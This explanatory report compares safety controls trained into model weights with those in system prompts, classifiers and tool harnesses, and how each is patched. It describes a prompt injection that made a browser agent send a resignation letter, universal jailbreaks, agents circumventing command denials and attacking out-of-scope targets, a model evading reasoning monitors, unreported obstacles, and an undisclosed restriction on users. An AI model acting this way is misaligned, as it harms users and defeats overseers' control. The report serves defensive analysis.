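# Safety controls in model weights or in the surrounding scaffolding: which can be patched?

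## Where a safety control can sit, and what it takes to patch one

A safety control is anything that makes an AI system refuse or avoid a harmful action. In systems built on large language models, developers put these controls either in the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, or in the scaffolding, which is everything the operator puts around the weights. Changing the weights requires training. Three parts of the scaffolding matter here. The system prompt is text the operator places before the user's input to instruct the model. A classifier is a smaller automated system that reads inputs, outputs or the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) and can block a response. The tool harness is the ordinary software that runs tool calls for an agent, a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a mail account. The harness also sets the agent's permissions,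 its sandbox and the points where a person must confirm.

So a control can sit in four places: training, the system prompt, a classifier or the tool harness. Controls in all four sometimes fail, often after release, when people already rely on the system. A patch is a change made after release to stop a known safety failure. The term comes from software, and how well it fits depends a good deal on where the failed control sits.

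### One harmful request, one agent action

Suppose a user asks a hosted chatbot for help growing a dangerous virus. The operator's software first puts the system prompt in front of the question, so the model reads the operator's rules and the user's words as one text. The model's reply then depends mostly on its training, in which developers fine-tuned it on examples of refusals and rewarded it for declining such requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's July 2026 flagship, avoided unsafe output on 94.3% of severe biology prompts with no other safeguard running.

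OpenAI also runs classifiers in two tiers. A fast classifier checks every conversation for biology or cybersecurity content and passes whatever it flags to a slower reasoning model, which compares the reply with a written taxonomy of threats and blocks high-risk replies. On a deliberately hard test set, the two tiers together caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. OpenAI trains the refusals and the classifiers separately so that they will not fail on the same prompts. If their failures were fully independent, about 0.3% of severe biology requests (0.057 × 0.052) would get past both. This estimate is optimistic because the two test sets differ and attackers look for prompts on which both layers fail. The tool harness plays no part in this example because the harm is in the text itself.

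A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. It is universal if it works across a class of harmful requests. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes an early example in which ChatGPT users could add one block of text to almost any forbidden question and get an answer. Universality matters most for long tasks. OpenAI reasons that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each one soon finds the work impractical.

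An agent's action takes a longer route through the system. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, that the company's own automated attacker discovered. The attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, took its instructions as genuine, and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. This is prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly obeys instructions hidden in a web page, file or tool result. The user's request was harmless, so a control that looks only for harmful requests would not have stopped the attack.

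A control in any of the four places could stop that letter. Training can teach the model to ignore instructions embedded in content, and OpenAI trained a new version of the Atlas agent against such attacks. The system prompt can tell the model to ask before it sends mail. A classifier can scan the incoming email or detect that the agent has strayed from its task. The harness can hold every outgoing message until the user clicks to approve it, so the letter stays a draft whatever the model decides.

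A confirmation step can sit in the model or in the harness. For computer use, OpenAI writes the confirmation policy into the system message and trains the model to follow it, so the model judges whether a given step needs the user's approval. Injected text that misleads the model may also distort that judgement. The harness can instead enforce confirmation without involving the model.

### What a patch physically changes, and who can change it

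To patch trained behaviour, a developer gathers examples of the failure, trains the model further, tests the result and replaces the very large file of weights on every server. Only someone who holds the weights and can train them can do this, so a business that rents the model over the internet has to wait. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, put major model updates at once or twice a year and attribute this to computing cost, data collection and long validation. The largest developers already update more often than that, and OpenAI shipped the Atlas fix, a narrower retraining, to all of the browser's users between major releases.

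The model provider can patch a system prompt by editing its text, and a company that builds a product on the model can do the same within its own part of the prompt. OpenAI says it keeps its confirmation rules in the system prompt partly so that it can "rapidly update" the policy.

An operator can patch a classifier without changing the main model. They can retrain the classifier, change the score at which it blocks, or, if it is a language model that follows written instructions, rewrite those instructions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes the practice of that industry body, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It notes that downstream companies can build such classifiers from freely available models, so more people can make this kind of patch than can retrain the main model.

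A harness patch changes code or settings, such as by removing a permission, tightening a sandbox rule or adding a confirmation. Any competent engineer at the company running the agent can write one, and sometimes the user can too. For example, OpenAI advises people to run the Atlas agent logged out of their accounts when the task allows it, which in effect changes the agent's permissions.

The line between weights and scaffolding is less clear than these four names suggest. A classifier that reads activations sits outside the model, but OpenAI has to train a separate one for each model because activation patterns differ. A system prompt also sits outside the model, but it works as a control only because the model has been trained to give it priority. A learned prefix goes in front of the input, as a system prompt does, but consists of trained numbers. Small adapters insert trained numbers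 between the model's layers and leave the original weights unchanged. Controls also move from one place to another. OpenAI used to add cautious wording to its prompts to stop coding agents from overwriting users' files. For GPT-5.6, it trained the caution into the model and dropped the extra wording.

### Five questions about a fix

Patchability, as the word is used here, covers five questions:

1. How soon can someone deploy the fix?
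2. How well can anyone check that it works?
3. What does it break?
4. How long does it hold against people trying to get round it?
5. How many running copies of the system does it reach?

A fix can do well on one of these and badly on another. Fixes are easiest to check when the control is a rule. An engineer can read a permission list and confirm that the agent has no way to send mail, but a tester can only sample the behaviour of a retrained model. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the field lacks reliable methods for measuring how well such training has worked.

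The two main forms of breakage are regressions, where something works worse after a change than before it, and false positives, where a safeguard blocks a harmless request. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a way past the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic trained a new classifier in response. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Some false positives are deliberate, because Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a band of probably benign requests, which it calls a safety margin, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only something harmless.

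The usual measure of a fix is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain the forbidden behaviour. OpenAI used a variant that counts completed tasks. Its automated search found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark, against 83.6% for the model without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's capability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and after further mitigations it succeeded on none.

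That zero applies to only one attack. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models and their safeguards, found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round of its testing of the same system, often within hours. It could see details of the safeguards that real attackers can't. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks reported, and UK AISI expects more testing to find similar ones.

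A patch's reach is the share of running copies that receive it. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can update every copy, so reach hardly matters. Reach is very important for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter.

### The exposure window

The question of speed needs a more exact form, because "we fixed it in two days" usually counts from the moment the developer heard about the problem. The exposure window runs from the first possible use of a flaw until the patch protects users:

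exposure window = time to detect + time to build + time to check + time to roll out

For a flaw that was present at launch, time is measured from launch. The following numbers are invented and only illustrate how the sum works when a developer can fix the same flaw with either a classifier or a retrained model.

| Step (invented figures, in days) | Classifier patch | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
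| Detect | 20 | 20 |
| Build | 2 | 12 |
| Check | 1 | 7 |
| Roll out | 1 | 3 |
| Exposure window | 24 | 42 |

After detection, the classifier patch takes 4 days and retraining takes 22, so the patch is more than five times as fast. The whole window is 43% shorter with the patch, at 24 days instead of 42, because both totals include the 20 days before the company detected the problem. If better reporting cut detection to 5 days, retraining would close the window on day 27, only three days later than the classifier patch with slow reporting. The window stays open for any copies that never receive the patch.

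Building and checking a patch overlap when testers and developers work in rounds, so their times don't simply add up. An operator can also end the exposure early by taking the model offline, but then everyone loses access to it.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about prompt injection, thinks centrally hosted systems have an advantage in detection because their operator can watch the whole user base for new attack patterns. Users attacked before the operator notices are still harmed. Outsiders who find a flaw often have trouble reporting it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, describe a universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported to xAI's safety address in October 2025, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want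 a third party to publish the time to fix for each model. Until someone does, outsiders have to reconstruct most exposure windows from company announcements.

### Where the comparison with software holds

Much of the comparison with software patching holds. Software makers take reports from outsiders, rank them by severity, fix the worst first and send out the fix, and AI developers are setting up the same process. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed a jailbreak rating in the style of CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). When Arif and colleagues write that developers can patch language models "much like software", they are referring to distribution, in which a vendor ships a small file and the customer applies it without replacing the model.

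Patching a model differs from patching software because the faults differ. A bug in code is a definite mistake in an identifiable place, and once an engineer corrects it, that bug is gone. A jailbreak exploits a boundary that the model learned from examples, between requests to answer and requests to refuse. Better data sharpens this boundary, as CNAS explains, but no model generalises perfectly from its training data, so some part of the boundary stays exploitable. Moving it to block a reported attack may still let similar attacks through. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of safety training in general, that developers patch the specific attack mechanism while many similar ones may remain. The limit applies to trained classifiers too, since they also learn their boundary from examples.

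In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre compares prompt injection with its closest software parallel. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this by writing parameterised queries, which stop the database from ever treating user input as a command. This works because databases handle commands and data differently. A language model doesn't make that distinction. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whether the operator or an attacker wrote it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and advises designers to use ordinary deterministic software to limit what the system can do.

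People disagree about how pessimistic this should make anyone about individual fixes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google opposes disclosure programmes for jailbreaks, arguing that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term effort across disciplines. They reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both positions are compatible with an inexact boundary, because a quick patch can remove a large class of attacks and still leave others. Under Anthropic's draft severity scale, assessors may raise a jailbreak's rating if it exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch.

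Of the four places, only the tool harness has faults that engineers can remove for good, because it is ordinary code with ordinary bugs. Even so, a known fix protects nobody until people install it. Security researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but according to David C, the attacks didn't peak until around 2010, because few of the websites that had come to depend on databases had dealt with the risk.

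## The case for training safety into the weights

The case for training safety into the weights starts from requests whose harm depends on meaning and circumstances. An engineer can write a rule that keeps an agent from sending mail, but not one that separates a vaccine researcher's question from a bioterrorist's, because both may use nearly the same words. People who favour training can still see value in other controls. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the company's flagship model that September, calls alignment (getting the model's own behaviour to match what people intend) the "primary lever" against misaligned behaviour, with monitoring as an additional layer.

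### The argument, premise by premise

One argument for training safety into the weights is that the model has the context of a request. By the time it answers, it has processed the operator's rules, every earlier message, the files it opened and its own reasoning. In OpenAI's harder tests on self-harm and violence, usually no single message reveals what the user intends, so a filter that scored messages one at a time would miss it. An outside monitor can also read the whole exchange, and OpenAI runs one over Astra's reasoning and actions when the model uses tools. But that monitor runs while the agent acts, and OpenAI concedes that harmful actions can occur before it intervenes. This delay doesn't arise when the model itself declines to act. However, the model has only the current conversation to go on, and OpenAI uses a separate system to combine warning signs from several conversations.

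Training is also supposed to produce judgement that carries over to cases a rule's writer did not foresee. One relevant OpenAI test involves Codex, the company's coding agent, in which a second model reviews risky commands and can deny them. The test starts just after a denial, and OpenAI built it only after Astra's training was complete. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the denial in 5% of runs, and Astra in none.

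The other test followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a hacking evaluation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took the hardest problems from that evaluation and planted easier targets in the surrounding test infrastructure, which the model was not supposed to attack. Sol, without its production safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets in 55.4% of cases, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI had not built training environments for this test, although its training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

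That is decent evidence that trained restraint generalises, but it comes from one developer comparing two models that differ in many other ways. The restraint is also incomplete. When the barrier was an access error or a content warning, Astra still looked for a way round it in 19% of runs, down from 64% for Sol. OpenAI says its models' awareness of being tested limits what such results can show.

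A trained control also goes wherever the weights go. OpenAI's misalignment monitor doesn't cover Astra in one of the company's programming interfaces, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. In another interface it can send alerts about certain requests but can't pause the conversation. Astra's trained refusals need no such arrangements, because every interface runs the same weights. (Someone who holds the weights can train the refusals out again, which matters mainly for open-weight models.)

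*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) argues for "safety-capability parity", meaning that a safety mechanism should be as sophisticated as the model it guards. If a small filter guards a large model, the model will understand some requests that the filter can't, and attackers will look for those requests. A control trained into the model can at least draw on the model's full abilities.

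The experiments in the same paper complicate that last step. Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models in the spring of 2023, and traced their failures to how developers had trained them. One cause was competing objectives. Developers reward a model for following instructions as well as for safety, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict. The other was mismatched generalisation. Pretraining uses far more varied text than safety training, so a model gains abilities that its safety training does not cover. Attacks based on these ideas succeeded on over 96% of the harmful prompts, including all 32 from the developers' own red-teaming. A model can therefore have the ability to interpret a request without its safety training affecting the response. Parity requires safety training as broad as the model's capabilities, and Wei and colleagues did not expect scale alone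 to provide it.

Those models are long obsolete, but weak overseers are still a problem. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitors that read its reasoning, the model sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. But an operator can make the outside monitor strong too, and OpenAI's second-tier classifier is a reasoning model. Parity therefore counts against relying on a weak filter, but leaves open whether the capable safeguard should sit inside the model or next to it. Putting it inside saves compute, because a second strong model has to read a great deal of traffic. OpenAI says its monitoring of Astra takes significant compute.

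### How developers make the fix

Suppose testers find that a model gives dangerous help with one family of laboratory questions. The developer first collects failures from real traffic, human red-teamers and, increasingly, automated attackers. OpenAI trained one such attacker, GPT-Red, by self-play reinforcement learning, so that it keeps discovering new attack strategies and can use large amounts of computing power to generate new examples. For Astra's biology training, OpenAI combined production conversations with synthetic ones seeded from threat scenarios, to cover many dangerous agents and high-risk workflows.

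The developer then specifies what the model should have done. People or another model may write the ideal answer to each prompt, or the developer may write a policy and have a grader score answers against it. The set also needs harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones, such as ordinary questions about the same microbes. Without them, the easiest thing for the model to learn is to refuse the whole subject.

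Training can take two forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the weights to make each token of the ideal answer more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, the grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement learning suits agents because the grader can score a whole sequence of actions. OpenAI built practice environments from traces of real cybersecurity work to teach Astra to act safely as well as answer safely.

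Re-evaluation has to cover more than the reported failure. OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks to see whether any work again. For its fixed jailbreak tests, it also took half the prompts from an attacker model that had supplied no training data, since a model might otherwise score well by recognising an attacker from its training. If the retrained model passes, the developer releases the new weights.

In biology, a round of safety training reduced unsafe answers to severe prompts from 5.7% in Sol to 0.2% in Astra, and unsafe answers to dual-use prompts (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) from 8.9% to 3.0%. As a side effect, refusals of benign prompts doubled, though only from 1.1% to 2.2%.

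Gains from repeated rounds of training add up. On OpenAI's test of injections planted in search results and function calls, the score rose from 0.423 for GPT-5.1 to 0.568 for GPT-5.2, 0.697 for GPT-5.4 and 0.910 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then retired the test because recent models had saturated it. However, the improvement took three major steps, and anyone using an earlier model in the meantime had only that model's level of protection.

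### What training changed in Astra

OpenAI put most of its new effort against cyber misuse of GPT-5.6 into the system around the model, including activation classifiers, but turned to the model itself for Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which reduced the share that got through by nearly four-fifths.

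The comparison probably overstates Astra's improvement somewhat. In the system card's fixed jailbreak tests, attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says it expected those earlier models to score lower. If the cyber figures come from similar prompts, part of the gap is due to this targeting. Astra also improved on earlier models in a separate test with attackers that adapt over several turns. This is better evidence because OpenAI kept these attackers out of training and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained against.

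OpenAI also trained a second, stricter boundary into Astra, which it can switch on without further training. Astra helps ordinary users with a good deal of dual-use security work, but refuses most of it for accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. A similar setting exists for biology, and with it on, Astra scored 0.977 for safe completion across a wider set of dual-use prompts. This design splits the control between the weights, which hold the trained behaviour, and the scaffolding, where OpenAI's account systems control who encounters it. Staff can change who is restricted as fast as any other setting, but fixing a flaw in the boundary itself would still require more training. The switch also depends on OpenAI assessing accounts correctly, and the company calls account-level enforcement a "coarse tool" that may catch valuable defensive work.

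Trained refusals can also lapse between one model and the next. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, asked the new model for help evading the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. With the biology classifiers switched off, earlier pre-release models had refused every such request, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1%. SecureBio reported this on October 30, and on November 6 it received an updated variant that refused 100%.

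OpenAI may have restored the refusals in a week without retraining, because the variants shared the same underlying checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) and differed in their safeguard configurations. The lapse did not expose the version meant for the public, because the production classifiers blocked every request throughout. SecureBio still wants refusals in the model as well, because attackers may get past classifiers with a jailbreak and developers may disable them for trusted customers.

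### Overwrite protection moves from the prompt to the weights

OpenAI's change to protect users' files offers a rare chance to compare the same control in a model's weights and in its prompt. The test gives a coding agent a task in a workspace where testers have planted a user's changes and data, and the agent must finish the task without overwriting them. OpenAI trained this caution into GPT-5.6 instead of adding cautious wording to the prompt, and also aimed to give the agent more autonomy by doing so.

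| Model | Avoids overwriting | Avoids overwriting and completes the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

Sol matched GPT-5.5 on the combined score but did worse on avoidance alone, with overwrites rising from 12% of cases to 17%, a drop in performance that OpenAI called slight. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed training the behaviour into the model but called this a "scary place to see performance going backwards". If GPT-5.5's score includes the help of the cautious wording, as in OpenAI's earlier evaluations, then training replaced most but not all of the prompt's effect. The smaller models, Terra and Luna, did worse still, so a company that trains a behaviour into a family of models can't assume that each one learns it equally well.

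In return, the company gets a default that no longer depends on the prompt containing the right sentence. A developer who builds a product on GPT-5.6 and has never heard of the overwriting problem still gets most of the protection.

Astra provides stronger evidence for training. OpenAI tested its models in simulated offices with email, project management and sales software, where ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files made mistakes easy. It ran each model with and without the confirmation policy in its instructions. The policy cut Sol's rate of misaligned outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra's rate was 3.4% without the policy and 3.0% with it, so Astra did better without the policy than Sol did with it. The policy still reduced Astra's unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%, but it made almost no difference to data leaks (4.3% without it, 4.5% with it). These results suggest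 that a well-trained model depends less on its prompt for safety. However, OpenAI ran the tests itself and designed them to provoke failures, so the rates are a poor guide to how often agents go wrong in ordinary use.

### Fixes lighter than full retraining

Supporters of training can argue that a trained fix need not change the whole model. This addresses the objection that retraining a huge model in response to every report is too slow and costly.

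The learned prefix that Arif and colleagues developed is about as small as such a fix gets. A language model turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers before processing it, and the prefix adds 50 lists that correspond to no actual words. In the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, each list has 4,096 numbers, so the whole prefix has 204,800, or about 0.003% of the model's size. At two bytes per number, the prefix takes up roughly 0.4 megabytes, while the model takes up more than 13 gigabytes.

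To train the prefix, Arif and colleagues need a second model that already behaves better. They need only its answers, not its weights. In the first stage, they adjust the prefix so that the flawed model imitates those answers token by token. The second stage uses direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of answers. For each prompt, the safer model's answer is the preferred one and the flawed model's original answer is the rejected one. Training then minimises

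loss = −log σ(β × r)

r = log [P_new(preferred) / P_old(preferred)] − log [P_new(rejected) / P_old(rejected)]

P_old is the probability that the flawed model gives an answer, and P_new is that probability with the prefix added. The value r grows as the prefix makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, usually 0.1 here, controls the strength of the preference constraint. Training changes only the prefix. Arif and colleagues found that imitation alone produced fluent text but limited safety gains, while preference training alone improved safety but made the writing worse.

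They tried the method on toxic language, gender bias and compliance with harmful requests, using small open-weight models such as LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma. In all three, the patched model came close to the safer model it had learned from, while a plain written instruction, such as "Generate safe responses", helped much less. When they sent each model 320 harmful prompts from a standard test set, the patched model's attack success rate fell to about the safer model's level. The same automated judge, LlamaGuard-3, picked the training pairs and graded the results, so the prefix may have learned some of that judge's blind spots.

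Adapters are the main alternative. LoRA, a widely used kind, adds the product of two small trained matrices to the model's existing weight matrices, and a higher "rank" means larger matrices. Arif and colleagues compared it with the prefix on toxicity in the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2:

| Method | Trained numbers | Training time | Added running cost | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
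| Learned prefix | 0.2 million | 1.70 hours | 2.5% | 69% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 2.5 million | 2.00 hours | 22.5% | 69% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 40 million | 2.32 hours | 24.0% | 73% |

The large adapter removed a little more toxicity with about 200 times as many trained parameters. The prefix has a clearly smaller file and takes less compute to run, though engineers can fold a finished LoRA adapter into the weights and avoid most of the extra compute. All the methods take about two hours to train, which suggests that for a small model the slow parts of a fix are gathering the data and testing the result. It is unclear how far this applies to a model of Astra's size, since the study did not include one.

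The prefixes that Arif and colleagues use as patches combined poorly in their own tests, although the paper describes them as composable. With no prefix, the toxic rate on the toxicity test prompts was 100%. A toxicity prefix reduced it to 43%, but averaging that prefix with a separately trained bias prefix returned it to 100%. Freezing the toxicity prefix and training a second one alongside it gave 83%. The best compromise was to train the toxicity prefix further on bias while mixing in some of the old toxicity examples. This nearly eliminated explicitly gendered language but raised the toxic rate from 43% to 58%. A software vendor may ship dozens of small patches a year, and here the second one undid part of the first.

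The method is also limited by its need for a safer model to copy. That model can come from a different family, and Arif and colleagues used one called Aya-23 to patch LLaMA models. But a developer whose newest model fails in a new way may have no better-behaved model to copy. Arif and colleagues present the prefix as an interim fix between major releases that complements full training, and they leave open how well it would work against stronger adaptive attacks.

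A prefix also lacks one advantage of training, because it isn't part of the weights. A customer who never loads it is still running the unpatched model.

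## The case for classifiers and system prompts that can be updated at any time

Developers who keep controls outside the model expect every control to fail eventually and want to be able to replace it easily when it does. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) gives historical evidence for this expectation. Computer vision researchers spent a decade and wrote thousands of papers on making image classifiers robust to attack, with limited progress. In language models, attackers took only hours to break one of the best defences of 2024, which altered the model itself to prevent harmful output. Anthropic, discussing its own products, says it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

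If no defence lasts, how easily operators can change a defence matters as much as its initial strength. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, list several drawbacks of building robustness into the model: it may affect the model's performance, leaves less flexibility for patching, and complicates an already complex training process. A separate classifier avoids these problems. Replacing it can change which requests are blocked, but not how the model answers the requests that get through. Changes to a system prompt are less contained because the model reads the prompt along with the rest of its input, so a new sentence can affect answers on unrelated subjects.

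Even without attackers, changeable controls are useful because the right boundary sometimes moves while the model stays the same. Anthropic wants its cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5 to block searches for software vulnerabilities that other widely available models couldn't find, and it treats searches for easier ones as low-risk. The rule therefore depends on what those other models can do. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw back then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

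A refusal trained in 2021 would by now be blocking harmless work, and removing it would take more training. If a classifier does the blocking, the operator can change the rule instead. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of that later model may search for vulnerabilities but not develop exploits for them. Allowing these searches accounts for part of a 60% fall in false positives from the cybersecurity safeguards.

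### One model with two sets of safeguards

The clearest example of this separation is Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable to the general public with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. When a classifier fired, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead (a "fallback"), and the user received a notice. Anthropic released Mythos to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

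Anthropic also planned a third combination for biology researchers, which would keep the cybersecurity classifiers but not the biology and chemistry ones. To serve all three groups through training alone, the company would have needed several sets of weights or something like the switchable boundary that OpenAI trained into GPT-6 Astra.

Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so they allow a cleaner comparison than two differently trained models would. More than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, and Anthropic says Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos in those sessions. When the classifiers were set to block instead of falling back, Fable made no progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks. Nobody tried to evade the safeguards in that test, so it shows that the classifiers cover the right subjects but gives little evidence of how well they would withstand an attacker.

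The arrangement also relies heavily on the classifiers. Someone who gets past them reaches a model with Mythos's abilities, restrained only by its trained refusals and any later monitoring. Before launch, participants in an external bug bounty (which pays people to find flaws) found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic does not assume it can keep every attacker out, so it wants any remaining jailbreak to take enough time and resources that staff can detect it and respond before anyone uses it at scale.

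That plan works only if someone can see the attacks. Anthropic required 30-day retention of all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including from business customers, partly so that it could find new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. It later let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no retention while it prepared a system that keeps the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. A trained refusal works without such a record, although developers still need examples of its failures to improve it.

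Anthropic changed another Fable safeguard soon after launch. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable had been limiting its help with developing frontier language models without telling users, which Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, the company apologised, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and decided to make the restriction visible. Because the control sits outside the model, an operator can reverse such a decision quickly, but can also add a restriction that users don't know about.

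### Patching with a sentence

The simplest patch is a new instruction in the system prompt. For computer use, OpenAI trains its models to follow two confirmation policies, its own for high-risk actions and one that outside developers can configure. Training teaches the model to apply such policies in general, and the text of each policy contains the details. If staff find that the agent has been cancelling shared calendar events without asking, they can add that case to the policy, and the change applies to every conversation that starts with the new prompt. A bank that builds on the model can require more confirmations than a games company does, without either company training the model.

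OpenAI used the same kind of patch in November 2026. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A user who isn't told about the obstacle may think the work is finished. OpenAI added instructions to its coding agent, Codex, that substantially reduced the omissions.

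OpenAI had moved overwrite protection from the prompt into the weights. In this case, the trained behaviour had got worse, and the prompt partly corrected it without another round of training. The two episodes suggest that it is sensible to use an instruction until the behaviour can be trained into a later model. Until then, the fix reaches only people who use Codex. Developers who call GPT-6.2 from their own software, with their own prompt, don't get the fix unless they write a similar instruction.

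An instruction can still fail, because it is only part of the text from which the model predicts its next token. "Ask before deleting anything" makes a deletion command less likely but seldom impossible, and no separate software checks the command against the instruction before the command runs.

The priority that training gives to the system prompt, which OpenAI calls the instruction hierarchy, is also imperfect, even when there is no attacker. The model learns this priority from examples, so it is less reliable in situations the examples did not cover. An instruction may also be vague about the case at hand or conflict with the user's task. In OpenAI's office simulations, the confirmation policy more than halved GPT-5.6 Sol's misaligned outcomes but did not eliminate them.

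Attackers make the problem worse by writing text designed to override the operator's instructions. OpenAI tests for this with known injection attacks hidden in the output of connected services. GPT-5.1 scored 0.649 on that test, GPT-5.2 scored 0.971, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 1.000. Sol did less well on the harder test with search results and function calls. System prompts have therefore become much more dependable since GPT-5.1, but the improvement came from training, so patching an older model with an instruction works only as well as that model was trained to follow it.

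### From written rules to a classifier

A classifier can block a reply even when the main model ignores its instructions. The best-documented design is Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic introduced in 2025 to stop jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Building a classifier starts with a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what to allow and what to block. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the substances that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly. A language model then writes many examples of requests to allow and requests to block. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used one early data set of about 70,000 prompts in their work on classifiers that need less compute.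 Half of the prompts sought information about making biological weapons, and half were harmless.

The developers next use software to translate the examples into many languages and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise the subject even when it is disguised. They train the classifier, a smaller language model, on the resulting examples until it scores harmful text high and harmless text low.

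Finally, the developers choose a threshold, the score at which the system blocks. They can run the classifier on ordinary conversations and adjust the threshold until it refuses an acceptable share. Anthropic's researchers have often aimed to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. At that setting, a million similar conversations would lead to about 1,000 refusals. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also refuses more innocent people. Changing the threshold requires no training, so it is the quickest way to patch a classifier.

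The first generation of classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, blocking about 95% of the attacks that would have got past Claude's own training. In a public bug bounty, one participant found a universal jailbreak. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

Because the rules are in plain language, people who don't train models can help rewrite them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update of this kind. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the constitution to add detailed exemptions for harmless uses and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They generated new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use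 research while letting through more of the everyday questions, such as how to read a lab result.

In testing, the new classifier reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered fallbacks, which by then went to Claude Opus 5. None of these steps changed Fable's weights. Anthropic says that if it hadn't started with a very broad classifier, it would have had to delay the model's general release by weeks or months.

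The update arrived on August 7, about two months after launch. An operator can change a classifier at any time, but carefully rewriting its rules can take as long as a modest round of training. The June 2026 patch that made Fable's cybersecurity classifier stricter took about two weeks.

### Reading both sides of the conversation

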